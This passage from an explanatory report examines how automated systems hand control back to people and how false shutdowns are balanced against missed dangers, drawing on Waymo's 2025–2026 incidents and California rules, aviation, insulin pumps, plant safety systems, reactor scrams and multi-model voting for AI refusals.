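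Also on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles running a "traffic break" on Highway 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police cars in a traffic break weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or deal with an accident ahead. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. A driver who had never seen a traffic break would probably slow down and wait. The car may have detected a clear road ahead, but people could have been working there, relying on the police to keep traffic away.

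California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which decides where driverless cars may operate, barred Waymo from all the state's freeways on 11 November. The department found an "imminent hazard" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets but continued to carry passengers on city streets.

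On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, which Rivers reports cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed lanes. It still had no final remedy on 30 November, and Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. The second concerns junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car was obeying an officer's signals until something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo had completed the software update for this second recall on 6 November.

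The second recall is relevant to blackouts because police directed traffic by hand at some junctions on 20 December, and a car that crosses dark junctions more decisively must also notice an officer who is holding it back. These accounts do not link the November failures to the changes Waymo made after the blackout, but the school bus recall shows that a rule against blocking others can make a car move when it should stay still.

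Taking the cars off freeways put the service into a degraded mode, but the disruption was modest because passengers could still travel by slower roads. It is a simpler safeguard than relying on each car to recognise a closed lane, but it rules out every safe freeway trip to prevent a small number of dangerous ones. Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that is right, a crash rate does not count either kind of error here. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and the car that delayed the ambulance did not hit anything.

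### California's rules of April 2026

The California DMV adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, after the blackout and before the freeway ban, and summarised them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions took effect at once and others in stages. Several deal with problems that San Francisco's emergency services faced in December.

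Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. On 20 December, the average hotline call lasted five minutes, most of it spent waiting. Prompt answers would have freed dispatchers for other emergencies but would not have moved the cars. Staff first called at 5:28 p.m. about the car blocking the ambulance and were still asking for a field team 27 minutes later.

First responders must also have access to a manual override so they can move a car themselves. This is often the quickest way to clear a road, since the firefighters are already there, but it gives them a job that belongs to the company. At the March hearing, city officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to remove its cars, and Smith calls the practice a subsidy from cities to the developers. The crew at the substation had to move a car before the other units could reach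 the fire that had caused the blackout.

Local officials may now issue an emergency geofence, an electronic order that closes an area to automated vehicles. The company has two minutes to direct its cars out, and no others may enter. If cars violate the order, the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit. During the Grant Avenue fire, the city messaged companies at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. asking them to avoid the area, but a Waymo car still blocked a crew. The new order is binding, but as the law firm Covington describes the rule, the deadline applies to the company's instruction to its fleet. A car that cannot move, or is waiting for an agent, may still be in the area after two minutes.

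The regulations require companies to report vehicle immobilisations, system failures and hard braking, so the regulator can see needless stops as well as crashes. For the opposite error, driving on when the car should stop, police have been able since 1 July to issue a notice of noncompliance if an automated vehicle breaks a traffic law. The company then has 72 hours to respond. The DMV may also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather. The freeway ban restricted Waymo's locations in this way, whereas the suspension of Cruise's permits in 2023 took all its driverless cars off California's roads.

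The DMV's summary lists no limit on how long a stopped car may block a road. SB 1246, a bill in the California Legislature, proposed one. Companies would have to clear an obstructing vehicle within five minutes of detecting the obstruction if the vehicle could still drive, or within 30 minutes if it needed field staff or a tow truck. Thirty minutes is a long time for an ambulance to wait, but the limit would force companies to keep recovery crews close to their cars.

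Some of the regulations may be changed or overturned. Covington notes that requirements for vehicle equipment, such as the two-way voice link for emergencies, may conflict with federal authority over vehicle design. The Teamsters union has also promised legal action over the regulations, which open California's roads to driverless heavy trucks.

### The federal letter and the commission's proceeding

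In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of automated vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Excerpts from the letter in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* describe driverless cars blocking ambulances and firefighters, but also driving into active emergency scenes and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency told developers to focus on the problem immediately and arranged to hear their solutions by the end of the month.

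The excerpts set no response time or limit on blockages, so the letter is a warning rather than a technical standard. It still has some force because NHTSA can open investigations and press for recalls. The same announcement lists the agency's efforts to remove regulations it considers barriers to innovation and describes early work on performance standards for automated vehicles.

The utilities commission opened its own proceeding on robotaxi passenger service in August 2025, before the blackout. In its January filing, Waymo argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in that proceeding, since the company had already identified improvements. The city asked for binding requirements that grow with the size of a company's fleet. Each company would write an emergency plan, consult local agencies on it and test it with them in exercises. The city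 also wanted the commission to reject claims that the number, length and location of stoppages on public roads are confidential.

The city's case rests on larger fleets and larger emergencies to come, not on how much of December's congestion the robotaxis caused. Waymo's recalls covered 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and, less than a year later, 4,488. An exercise could test whether anyone answers the hotline and how long a recovery crew takes to arrive, although an emergency plan would not show in advance how many cars will stop in an earthquake.

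On 14 August 2026, the commission approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). Three weeks later, Commissioner Baker proposed rules for the first stage of the proceeding in CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which needs a vote of the full commission to take effect. The city had warned in February that companies cooperate most with local agencies while a permit decision is pending, and the decision on Waymo's expansion was no longer pending when the rules were proposed.

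## What people can do when automation hands control back

Even if Waymo hired enough remote agents to answer every car immediately, their answers could still be poor. A person who takes over from an automatic system has to notice that it has stopped, understand the situation, choose what to do and do it. This takes time and depends on skills that the person may rarely use while the system is working. In San Francisco the main delay was the wait for an agent, but people can also struggle when they are already in the cockpit or wearing the device that stops.

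### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) sets out why people make weak fallbacks, focusing mainly on process plants such as chemical works. Bainbridge argues that designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can, leaving staff with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks can be arbitrary, and they usually include taking over when something goes wrong.

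Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced worker can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years watching the automation may control the plant like a novice, and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own corrections. They also take over when the process is already behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual to control.

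Taking over also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves. People gain this knowledge mostly by controlling the plant and seeing the results, and they recall it more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

Even a skilled person needs to know what the process is doing now, what it will probably do next and what they have already decided. Staff who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this knowledge. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act without it.

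People can pay attention to a display where almost nothing happens for only about half an hour, so they can't be relied on to watch the automation continuously. An alarm can monitor the automation instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making staff keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the staff have little basis for judging those decisions.

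When an AI system refuses a case, the refusal alerts people that they need to take over. This works only if the confidence score falls when the system is likely to be wrong. Refusal also makes taking over more difficult, because the refused cases are harder than average and the AI now handles the easy ones that would have kept people in practice.

### More automation, worse recovery

Experiments have since tested whether people cope worse with a failure when the automation had been doing more. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry it out. Its degree is higher if it covers later stages of these four or does more of the work within a stage. Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree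 of automation and by performance, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order).

While the automation worked, more automation was associated with better performance, with an average correlation of 0.51 across 16 experiments. When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, more automation was associated with worse performance, with an average correlation of −0.34 across nine experiments. The negative correlation was strongest, at −0.90, in experiments that compared automation that chose actions with automation that only supplied information, though only two of those experiments measured performance after a failure. This suggests that a radiologist would cope better with losing software that marks suspicious areas than with losing software that labels and files the scans.

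Rankings show the direction of an effect but not its size, and most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways.

### How fast drivers take over

The largest body of data on handovers comes from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all in simulators. Takeover time runs from the request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The mean was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 67 mph travels about 82 metres. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

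| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task* | 1.19 seconds longer |
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | 1.41 seconds shorter |
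| A request that the driver could anticipate* | 0.54 seconds shorter |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

A slower takeover isn't necessarily worse. The longest average takeover time came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they probably took longer because they had more time. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 11 studies, which found that drivers given more time took over later but better. According to that review, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver.

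In a later presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warned that average takeover times hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Takeover times also varied more when the average was longer. A designer who allowed only the average time would therefore give many drivers too little. Martens and Zhang also stressed that the meta-analysis measured how soon drivers acted, not how well.

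### Air France 447

Pilots can take control quickly and still lose the aircraft. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes how this happened to an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. At about 2:02 a.m., the captain left the cockpit to the two copilots. At 2:10:05, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a degraded mode.

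When the captain returned about a minute and a half later, the aircraft had stalled because its nose was too high relative to the airflow for the wings to produce enough lift. It was still stalled when it hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection. All 228 people on board died.

The disconnection gave the copilots manual control at high altitude, at night and without reliable speed readings. The degraded mode also removed the protection that normally prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft. BEA attributes the loss of a stable flight path to inappropriate control inputs after the disconnection. Neither the handover nor the lost protection itself put the aircraft into a stall. The crew didn't connect the lost speed readings with the relevant procedure and never recognised the stall, so they did not take the actions that could have ended it.

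Gaps in training and displays help explain these errors. The copilots had not trained for high altitude in either flying by hand or using the unreliable-airspeed procedure. No display clearly told them that the computers had found the speeds inconsistent. The flight directors, on-screen bars that guide a pilot's inputs, may at times have seemed to confirm that raising the nose was right. A stall warning sounded, but the crew did not respond to it. BEA made 41 recommendations, including some on pilot training, simulators and cockpit design.

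The investigators listed the causes without assigning a share of the blame to each. It was reasonable for the autopilot on Air France 447 to disconnect, because the speed data was unreliable. The software on the 737 MAX kept acting on false data when it should have switched off. Air France 447 shows that switching off can also end in disaster if the crew do not know what has failed or how to fly without it.

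### Do skills fade after AI assistance?

Bainbridge expected both manual and mental skills to fade. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that automation leaves pilots' hand-flying skills largely intact but does more damage to their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. This fits Air France 447, where the crew failed to recognise the stall, although they also handled the controls poorly.

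In medicine, the evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced such a system. When working without AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4 percent after it.

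Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this result as suggestive, not proven, because other things may have changed between the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists more specific objections. The patients differed in ways that affect detection, only 19 doctors took part, and the study did not report how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

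*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was withdrawn. The trial measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
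|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases. This is reassuring, but the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. The AI had not improved these doctors' results, so they may not have relied on it much.

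Experiments outside medicine have found that people perform worse soon after losing AI help. In a reading test with 168 participants, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) compared people who had lost an AI assistant with people who had never had one. On the last three problems, which both groups did unaided, those who had lost the assistant solved 76 percent and those who had never had it solved 89 percent. Those who had lost it also skipped more problems. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, although weaker solvers may have asked more often. Brief tests like these are weak evidence of how an expert's skills change over years.

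### Insulin pumps that hand back control

People with type 1 diabetes may face such handovers several times a week. A hybrid closed-loop insulin pump adjusts background insulin using a wearable glucose sensor, while the user still enters the carbohydrates in each meal. The first on the market, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, adjusted the insulin every five minutes in its automatic mode. If the sensor data were doubtful or glucose stayed high for too long, the pump left this mode and the user had to manage the insulin as with an ordinary pump. Some users therefore had to take over when their glucose was already high.

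In a three-month study of children aged 7 to 13, *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* recorded an average of 5.8 exits from automatic mode per child per week. None of the children had severe low blood sugar during the study, but their parents were closely involved.

The mode also took work to maintain. *Current Diabetes Technology* reports that users had to calibrate the sensor with a finger-prick test every 12 hours and whenever an alert prompted them. They needed another finger-prick test before using a sensor reading to choose a dose, according to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*.

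*Closed-loop systems* cites real-world figures showing that 33 percent of adults had given up the system after 12 months, and 30 percent of children after six. The main reasons included sensor errors, frequent alarms and the work of calibration. Others kept the pump but used automatic mode less. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* (Vijayanand, Stevenson and colleagues, 2022) found that time in the mode fell from 78 to 63 percent over six months among 71 young Australians. The harm from a refusal can therefore outlast it, because a user who abandons the system also loses its help when it works well.

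Medtronic's next pump, the 780G, handed back control much less often. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* found that 4,120 users spent 94 percent of the time in automatic mode, with 0.9 exits per user per week. The pump triggered 0.4 of these and the user 0.5. A newer sensor then removed the need for calibration, and *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G* reports about one exit every ten days with that sensor.

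These users are not directly comparable with the children in the earlier study. But *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a trial that compared the two pumps and also found fewer alerts with the newer one, whose users had glucose in the target range more of the time. Much of the improvement therefore came from making handovers rarer rather than from making people better at them. By Bainbridge's reasoning, rarer handovers should leave users less practised, but these users still deal with their insulin at every meal.

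### Designs that could help

Of the possible remedies, early and noticeable warnings have the most direct evidence, although it comes mainly from driving simulators. An AI system could warn people when its confidence is falling but still above the threshold for refusal. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest a warning when a system nears the edge of the conditions it was designed for. They admit that this edge may be hard to detect, and they illustrate their method with an invented air traffic system but do not test it. The time between warning and refusal may also be short, because a system can jump from refusing nothing to refusing nearly everything, as happened in Lawal and colleagues' power plant test.

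A gradual handover might give people time to understand the situation. For example, the AI could stop acting but continue to recommend actions for a few minutes. None of the experiments described here tested this for AI refusals. Bainbridge warned that people may not notice when automation fails gradually. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", so each stage of a handover would need a clear signal.

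Showing people why the system's confidence fell should also help, but the evidence is weak. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that better displays reduced the harm from automation failures, though they had too few experiments to rule out a benefit. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, reviewed 100 studies related to autonomous ships and found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. They propose displays that adjust their explanations to the state of the person on watch. An explanation can also take too long to read, which Larwood and colleagues count as a failure in its own right. In a cockpit, for example, a message that the airspeed readings disagree is more useful than a full account of how the computer reached that conclusion.

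Bainbridge suggested maintaining operators' skills through a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. In the driving studies, people resumed control a second faster the second time, but both attempts were within one experiment, so this is weak evidence about the effect of practice months before an emergency. If diagnostic skill fades faster than hand-flying skill, practice also has to include working out what has gone wrong.

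Another approach is to change how people use the AI day to day. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that giving people feedback on how they used an AI assistant led them to leave less of the thinking to it. The study did not show that they later performed better without the assistant than people who had never had one.

In a drill without the AI, a whole team runs the service by hand. The drill can show how long the team takes to stabilise the service, how many errors it makes, and which information disappears along with the AI. None of the studies above compares teams that hold such drills with teams that don't, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Drills also can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies, because written procedures can't cover every event and she found it ironic to train people to follow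 instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

### When people are a good fallback

Bainbridge considered manual shutdown a workable fallback if a process can safely be left for several minutes while someone works out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, well-practised responses can give people more time. If a failure does its damage within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do. She argued that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

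People also stay skilled if they do the work often enough. Staff who handle alarms all day get plenty of practice, and doctors who use AI during colonoscopies still perform the procedure themselves. A radiologist who receives only the scans an AI refuses to label may get much less practice. If a hospital takes 10,000 scans a year and the AI labels 90 percent of them, the radiologist still reads 1,000. If it labels 99.9 percent, the radiologist reads only ten, which are probably among the most unusual of the year.

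Chow's rule can speed up this loss of practice. In the invented hospital, if lack of practice lowers the radiologist's accuracy on refused scans from 97 to 90 percent, the quiet-day threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.88. The AI then labels 700 of every 1,000 scans instead of 400, so the radiologist reads half as many and may lose more skill. The hospital could slow this decline by also giving the radiologist a random sample of the scans that the AI would have labelled, though this would take extra reading time.

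## How process plants and reactors limit false shutdowns

For decades, chemical plants, oil platforms and nuclear reactors have relied on automatic responses to failures that happen too fast for people to handle. Their engineers count both missed shutdowns and unnecessary ones as errors.

In a process plant, a safety instrumented system can stop the process automatically, which is called a trip. Sensors measure something such as pressure, a logic unit compares the readings with a limit, and a valve closes if the readings cross it. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a pipeline with three pressure sensors, one logic unit and two shutdown valves. When the pressure reaches 48 bar, at least two sensors must report it, the logic unit must respond, and at least one valve must close.

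Engineers call a dangerous condition that requires a trip a demand. A dangerous undetected failure, such as a valve stuck open, leaves the system unable to respond, and nobody notices until the next test or demand. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, teaching slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, consider a component that fails this way twice in a million hours. With yearly tests, it passes an average of about 56 tests before one finds a failure.

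A spurious trip is a shutdown when no dangerous condition exists. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) distinguishes it from spurious operation, in which a single element such as a sensor acts falsely, and from spurious shutdown, in which the process stops. The distinction is useful because a good design can keep one false reading from causing a trip.

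Broken components cause some false trips. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 12. Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, also describe false demands, such as when a fire detector reacts to reflected sunlight or a welder's flame. The fail-closed default is a third cause, because some systems trip when they detect a dangerous fault in their own equipment, even though the process is fine.

### What a trip can damage

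A trip cools hot equipment quickly, and metal that cools unevenly can crack. A valve that slams shut can send a pressure surge back along the pipe. The plant may have to send gas it can no longer process to the flare to be burned. Staff must then restart the plant, which requires many manual steps and takes it through temperatures and pressures at which it seldom runs.

Lundteigen and Rausand's slides list stress on components and added risk during start-up among the reasons to worry about spurious trips. They also give an example in which the false action is itself the hazard. A production separator is a vessel that splits the flow from oil wells into oil, gas and water, and if its outlet valve closes by mistake, the wells keep feeding it. An airbag that inflates by mistake while someone is driving is a simpler example.

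Frequent false trips also weaken protection indirectly. Ye warns that operators lose trust in a system that keeps tripping and may bypass it, sometimes permanently.

The international standards only partly reflect this. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, classes a failure that causes a spurious trip as a "safe failure" because it assumes the trip puts the equipment into a safe state. IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries, also requires designers to specify a maximum allowable spurious trip rate for each safety function. Neither standard gives a formula for the rate, and Ye finds that engineers preoccupied with dangerous failures often ignore the requirement. Lundteigen and Rausand point to ISO/TR 12489, a technical report for the petroleum industry, under which designers should explicitly balance safety against production and confirm the balance by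 analysis.

### Voting among sensors

The usual way to reduce both errors is to install several sensors, or channels, that vote on whether to trip the plant. In a one-out-of-two design, either channel can trip it. A two-out-of-two design needs both channels, and a two-out-of-three design needs any two.

Let *d* be the rate of dangerous undetected failures in one channel, *s* its rate of false signals, *T* the time between tests and *R* the time needed to repair a false signal. If channels fail independently and failures are rare, the approximate formulas are:

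| Design | Probability of failure on demand | Spurious trip rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | *dT*/2 | *s* |
| One-out-of-two | (*dT*)²/3 | 2*s* |
| Two-out-of-two | *dT* | 2*s*²*R* |
| Two-out-of-three | (*dT*)² | 6*s*²*R* |

A single channel fails between two tests with probability *dT*. On average it fails halfway through the interval and stays failed until the next test, so it is out of action for a fraction *dT*/2 of the time. A one-out-of-two pair stops protecting the plant only when both channels have failed, which happens with probability (*dT*)². The later of the two failures comes, on average, two thirds of the way through the interval, so the pair is out of action for the last third, which gives (*dT*)²/3. A two-out-of-three system contains three such pairs, and the failure of any one pair disables it, so its figure is three times as large, or (*dT*)².

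The false trip rates follow from similar reasoning. In a one-out-of-two design, a false signal from either channel trips the plant, so the rate is twice that of a single channel. In a two-out-of-three design, any of the three channels can give the first false signal, but the plant trips only if one of the other two gives another before the repair is finished. The rate is therefore 3*s* × 2*sR*.

Suppose a channel has 0.02 dangerous failures and 0.1 false signals a year, staff test it yearly, and a repair takes 8 hours. A single channel then misses 1 percent of demands and trips the plant falsely once in ten years. A one-out-of-two system misses only 0.013 percent of demands but trips falsely once in five years. A two-out-of-two system almost eliminates false trips but misses 2 percent of demands. A two-out-of-three system improves on the single channel in both respects, missing 0.04 percent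 of demands and tripping falsely once in about 18,000 years.

The last figure is not credible because it assumes that two sensors can give false signals within the same eight hours only by coincidence.

### When channels fail together

Sensors from one manufacturer may share a design flaw. One technician may calibrate all three sensors wrongly, or ice may block them all, as probably happened to the airspeed probes on Air France 447. Engineers usually represent such common-cause failures with a beta factor, the share of a channel's failures that affect every channel at once. If a design needs more than one failure to cause the error, they treat the shared failures as an extra component whose failure causes the error despite the voting.

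With a beta factor of 5 percent, shared failures add 0.05 × *dT*/2, or 0.05 percentage points, to the probability of failure on demand, and 0.05*s*, or 0.005 a year, to the trip rate. The independent terms shrink slightly because only 95 percent of failures are independent.

| Design | Demands missed, no shared failures | Demands missed, 5% shared | False trips, no shared failures | False trips, 5% shared |
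|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 10 years |
| One-out-of-two | 0.013% | 0.062% | 1 in 5 years | 1 in 5 years |
| Two-out-of-two | 2% | 2% | 1 in 55,000 years | 1 in 200 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.040% | 0.086% | 1 in 18,000 years | 1 in 200 years |

With two-out-of-three voting, shared failures now cause 58 percent of missed demands and 99 percent of false trips. More reliable sensors would raise both percentages, because halving every failure rate halves the missed demands and false trips from shared failures but quarters those from independent failures. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, with sensors less than half as likely to fail and a beta factor of 10 percent, shared failures account for about 87 percent of the probability of failure on demand.

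The beta factor therefore matters most, and engineers know it poorly. It can also differ between failed shutdowns and false ones. A stuck actuator may stop a valve from closing when it should, but it will not make the valve close too early, so Lundteigen and Rausand use separate factors. They also compare formulas from different handbooks, one of which doubles the shared term for two-out-of-three systems. That would turn one false trip in 200 years into one in 100.

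Voting among sensors doesn't prevent false trips caused by the rest of the chain. In Ye's pipeline, the two valves form a one-out-of-two design because either can stop the flow, so either can also stop it by mistake. If each valve closed falsely as often as each sensor above gives a false signal, the valves would cause 0.2 false trips a year, 40 times as many as the three voting sensors.

### One sum for both errors

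The choice between designs depends on what each error costs. Let *n* be the number of demands a year, *P* the probability of failure on demand, *A* the cost of an accident, *F* the spurious trip rate and *C* the cost of a trip. The expected harm per year is

*nPA* + *FC*.

Unlike Chow's rule, this sum is for choosing equipment, not a threshold. Suppose there is one demand every ten years, and count all harm in units of one false trip. With the 5 percent beta factor, the sum gives:

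| Design | Accident costs 10 trips | Accident costs 1,000 trips | Accident costs 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | 0.11 | 1.1 | 10.1 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| Two-out-of-two | 0.025 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.006 | 0.09 | 0.87 |

Two-out-of-three has the lowest expected harm over a very wide range of accident costs. One-out-of-two does better only when an accident costs more than about 8,100 times as much as a trip, or $810 million if a trip costs $100,000. The choice is much closer for an engineer who can afford only two sensors. Two-out-of-two is best when an accident costs less than about 95 times as much as a trip, and one-out-of-two is best when it costs more than about 107 times as much. Between those ratios, a single sensor is slightly better than either.

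The calculation changes if a trip can lead to the accident. Suppose each restart has a probability *p* of ending in the same disaster that the system exists to prevent. The cost of a trip then includes *pA*, which grows with the cost of the accident, *A*. In this example, if *p* is above about one in 8,100, one-out-of-two is never the better choice, however costly the accident, because its extra false trips would cause more disasters than its extra protection would prevent. An engineer who counts only the lost production from each trip would miss this effect.

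The formulas also leave out how repairs affect protection. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a one-out-of-two pair that takes a month to repair after a dangerous failure. If staff disconnect both channels and keep the process running, the probability of failure on demand rises from about 0.003 to 0.15 percent. If they isolate only the faulty channel, it stays at about 0.006 percent. Stopping the process removes the danger from the calculation but requires a month-long shutdown.

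### Reactor scrams

A reactor trip, or scram, inserts control rods that end the chain reaction within seconds. But the fuel still gives off heat from radioactive decay, which pumps and valves have to carry away, so the reactor is safe only while its cooling works.

Nuclear risk assessments treat a trip as an event that could start an accident. *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines an initiating event as an unplanned event that forces an operating reactor to shut down, a definition that includes spurious trips. Analysts estimate how often each kind of event occurs, then work out the chance that the cooling systems fail afterwards.

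Johnson and Ma counted 46 initiating events in 2020, 42 in 2021 and 41 in 2022, although one trip can appear in several categories. Of the 41, they classed 34 as general transients, which did not directly impair the removal of decay heat. The other seven involved the loss of feedwater or of the condenser that normally receives the heat. General transients occurred about 0.4 times per year of reactor operation in 2022, compared with an average of almost 1 since 1988. The category combines spurious trips with turbine trips, manual shutdowns and other causes, so the totals do not show how many shutdowns were unnecessary.

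The NRC also scores each reactor on its unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, or roughly ten months. NRC's *Performance Indicators* sets the first threshold for concern at more than 3 scrams and the most serious at more than 25. The 2022 events average no more than 0.4 per 7,000 hours across all US reactors, so a reactor has to do far worse than average to reach the first threshold.

The indicator counts all manual and automatic scrams, whether or not they were necessary. A second indicator covers scrams with complications. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asks the NRC to abolish this second indicator in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026). It argues that the first indicator already includes these scrams, that inspectors follow up every one, and that nobody could tie the second indicator's threshold to the risk of core damage. Those are good reasons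 to doubt the second indicator's precision, but a count that doesn't separate clean shutdowns from troubled ones reveals little about how dangerous the shutdowns were. The institute also notes that an earlier version of the indicator raised concerns about unintended effects on operators' decisions, which are a risk with any score that makes a shutdown look bad.

*Operating Reactor Scrams*, a log of NRC reports on the trade website NukeWorker, has more recent counts. US reactors had 69 scrams in 2013, an average of 41 a year over the last five full years, and 19 in 2026 up to 10 November. Reactors took about 11 days on average to return to 95 percent power. At 41 scrams a year, that adds up to about 450 reactor-days a year below full power, though much of that time may go to repairing whatever caused the scram.

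The industry's section of NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) states that unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer over the past decade while safety systems have become more reliable. The second finding matters because plants could also reduce shutdowns by weakening protection. This is the industry's assessment of itself, but the two improvements are compatible. Better maintenance can prevent both false shutdowns and failures to shut down when needed, whereas a change in voting often reduces one by increasing the other.

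Software makes common-cause failure harder to estimate, because every channel may run the same code. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, attribute 19 unexpected US reactor trips between 2016 and 2023, about 5.6 percent of the total, to digital control failures. They also cite an earlier review that found 18 confirmed or potential common-cause failures among 97 digital events. That share is not a beta factor, because nobody knows how many single failures went unreported. Liu and colleagues conclude that the records still lack the operating hours and causes needed to estimate digital reliability in the usual way.

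### Voting among AI models

An AI system can use the same designs, with models as the channels and refusal as the trip. A one-out-of-two system refuses if either of two models flags an action, and a two-out-of-three system refuses if at least two of three models flag it.

Even with independent models, the gain from two-out-of-three voting is smaller than in the plant. Voting made false trips 1,800 times rarer there because a false trip required two false signals within the same eight hours. Models all evaluate the same case at the same time. If each of three independent models wrongly rejects 10 percent of safe actions, two or more will reject 2.8 percent, which is less than a fourfold improvement. Likewise, if each model fails to reject 10 percent of dangerous actions, two or more will miss 2.8 percent.

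Shared errors remove most of the remaining benefit. If half of each model's errors occur in all three at once, the figure is 5.8 percent. If nine tenths do, it is 9 percent, and the operator is paying for three models that perform roughly as well as one.

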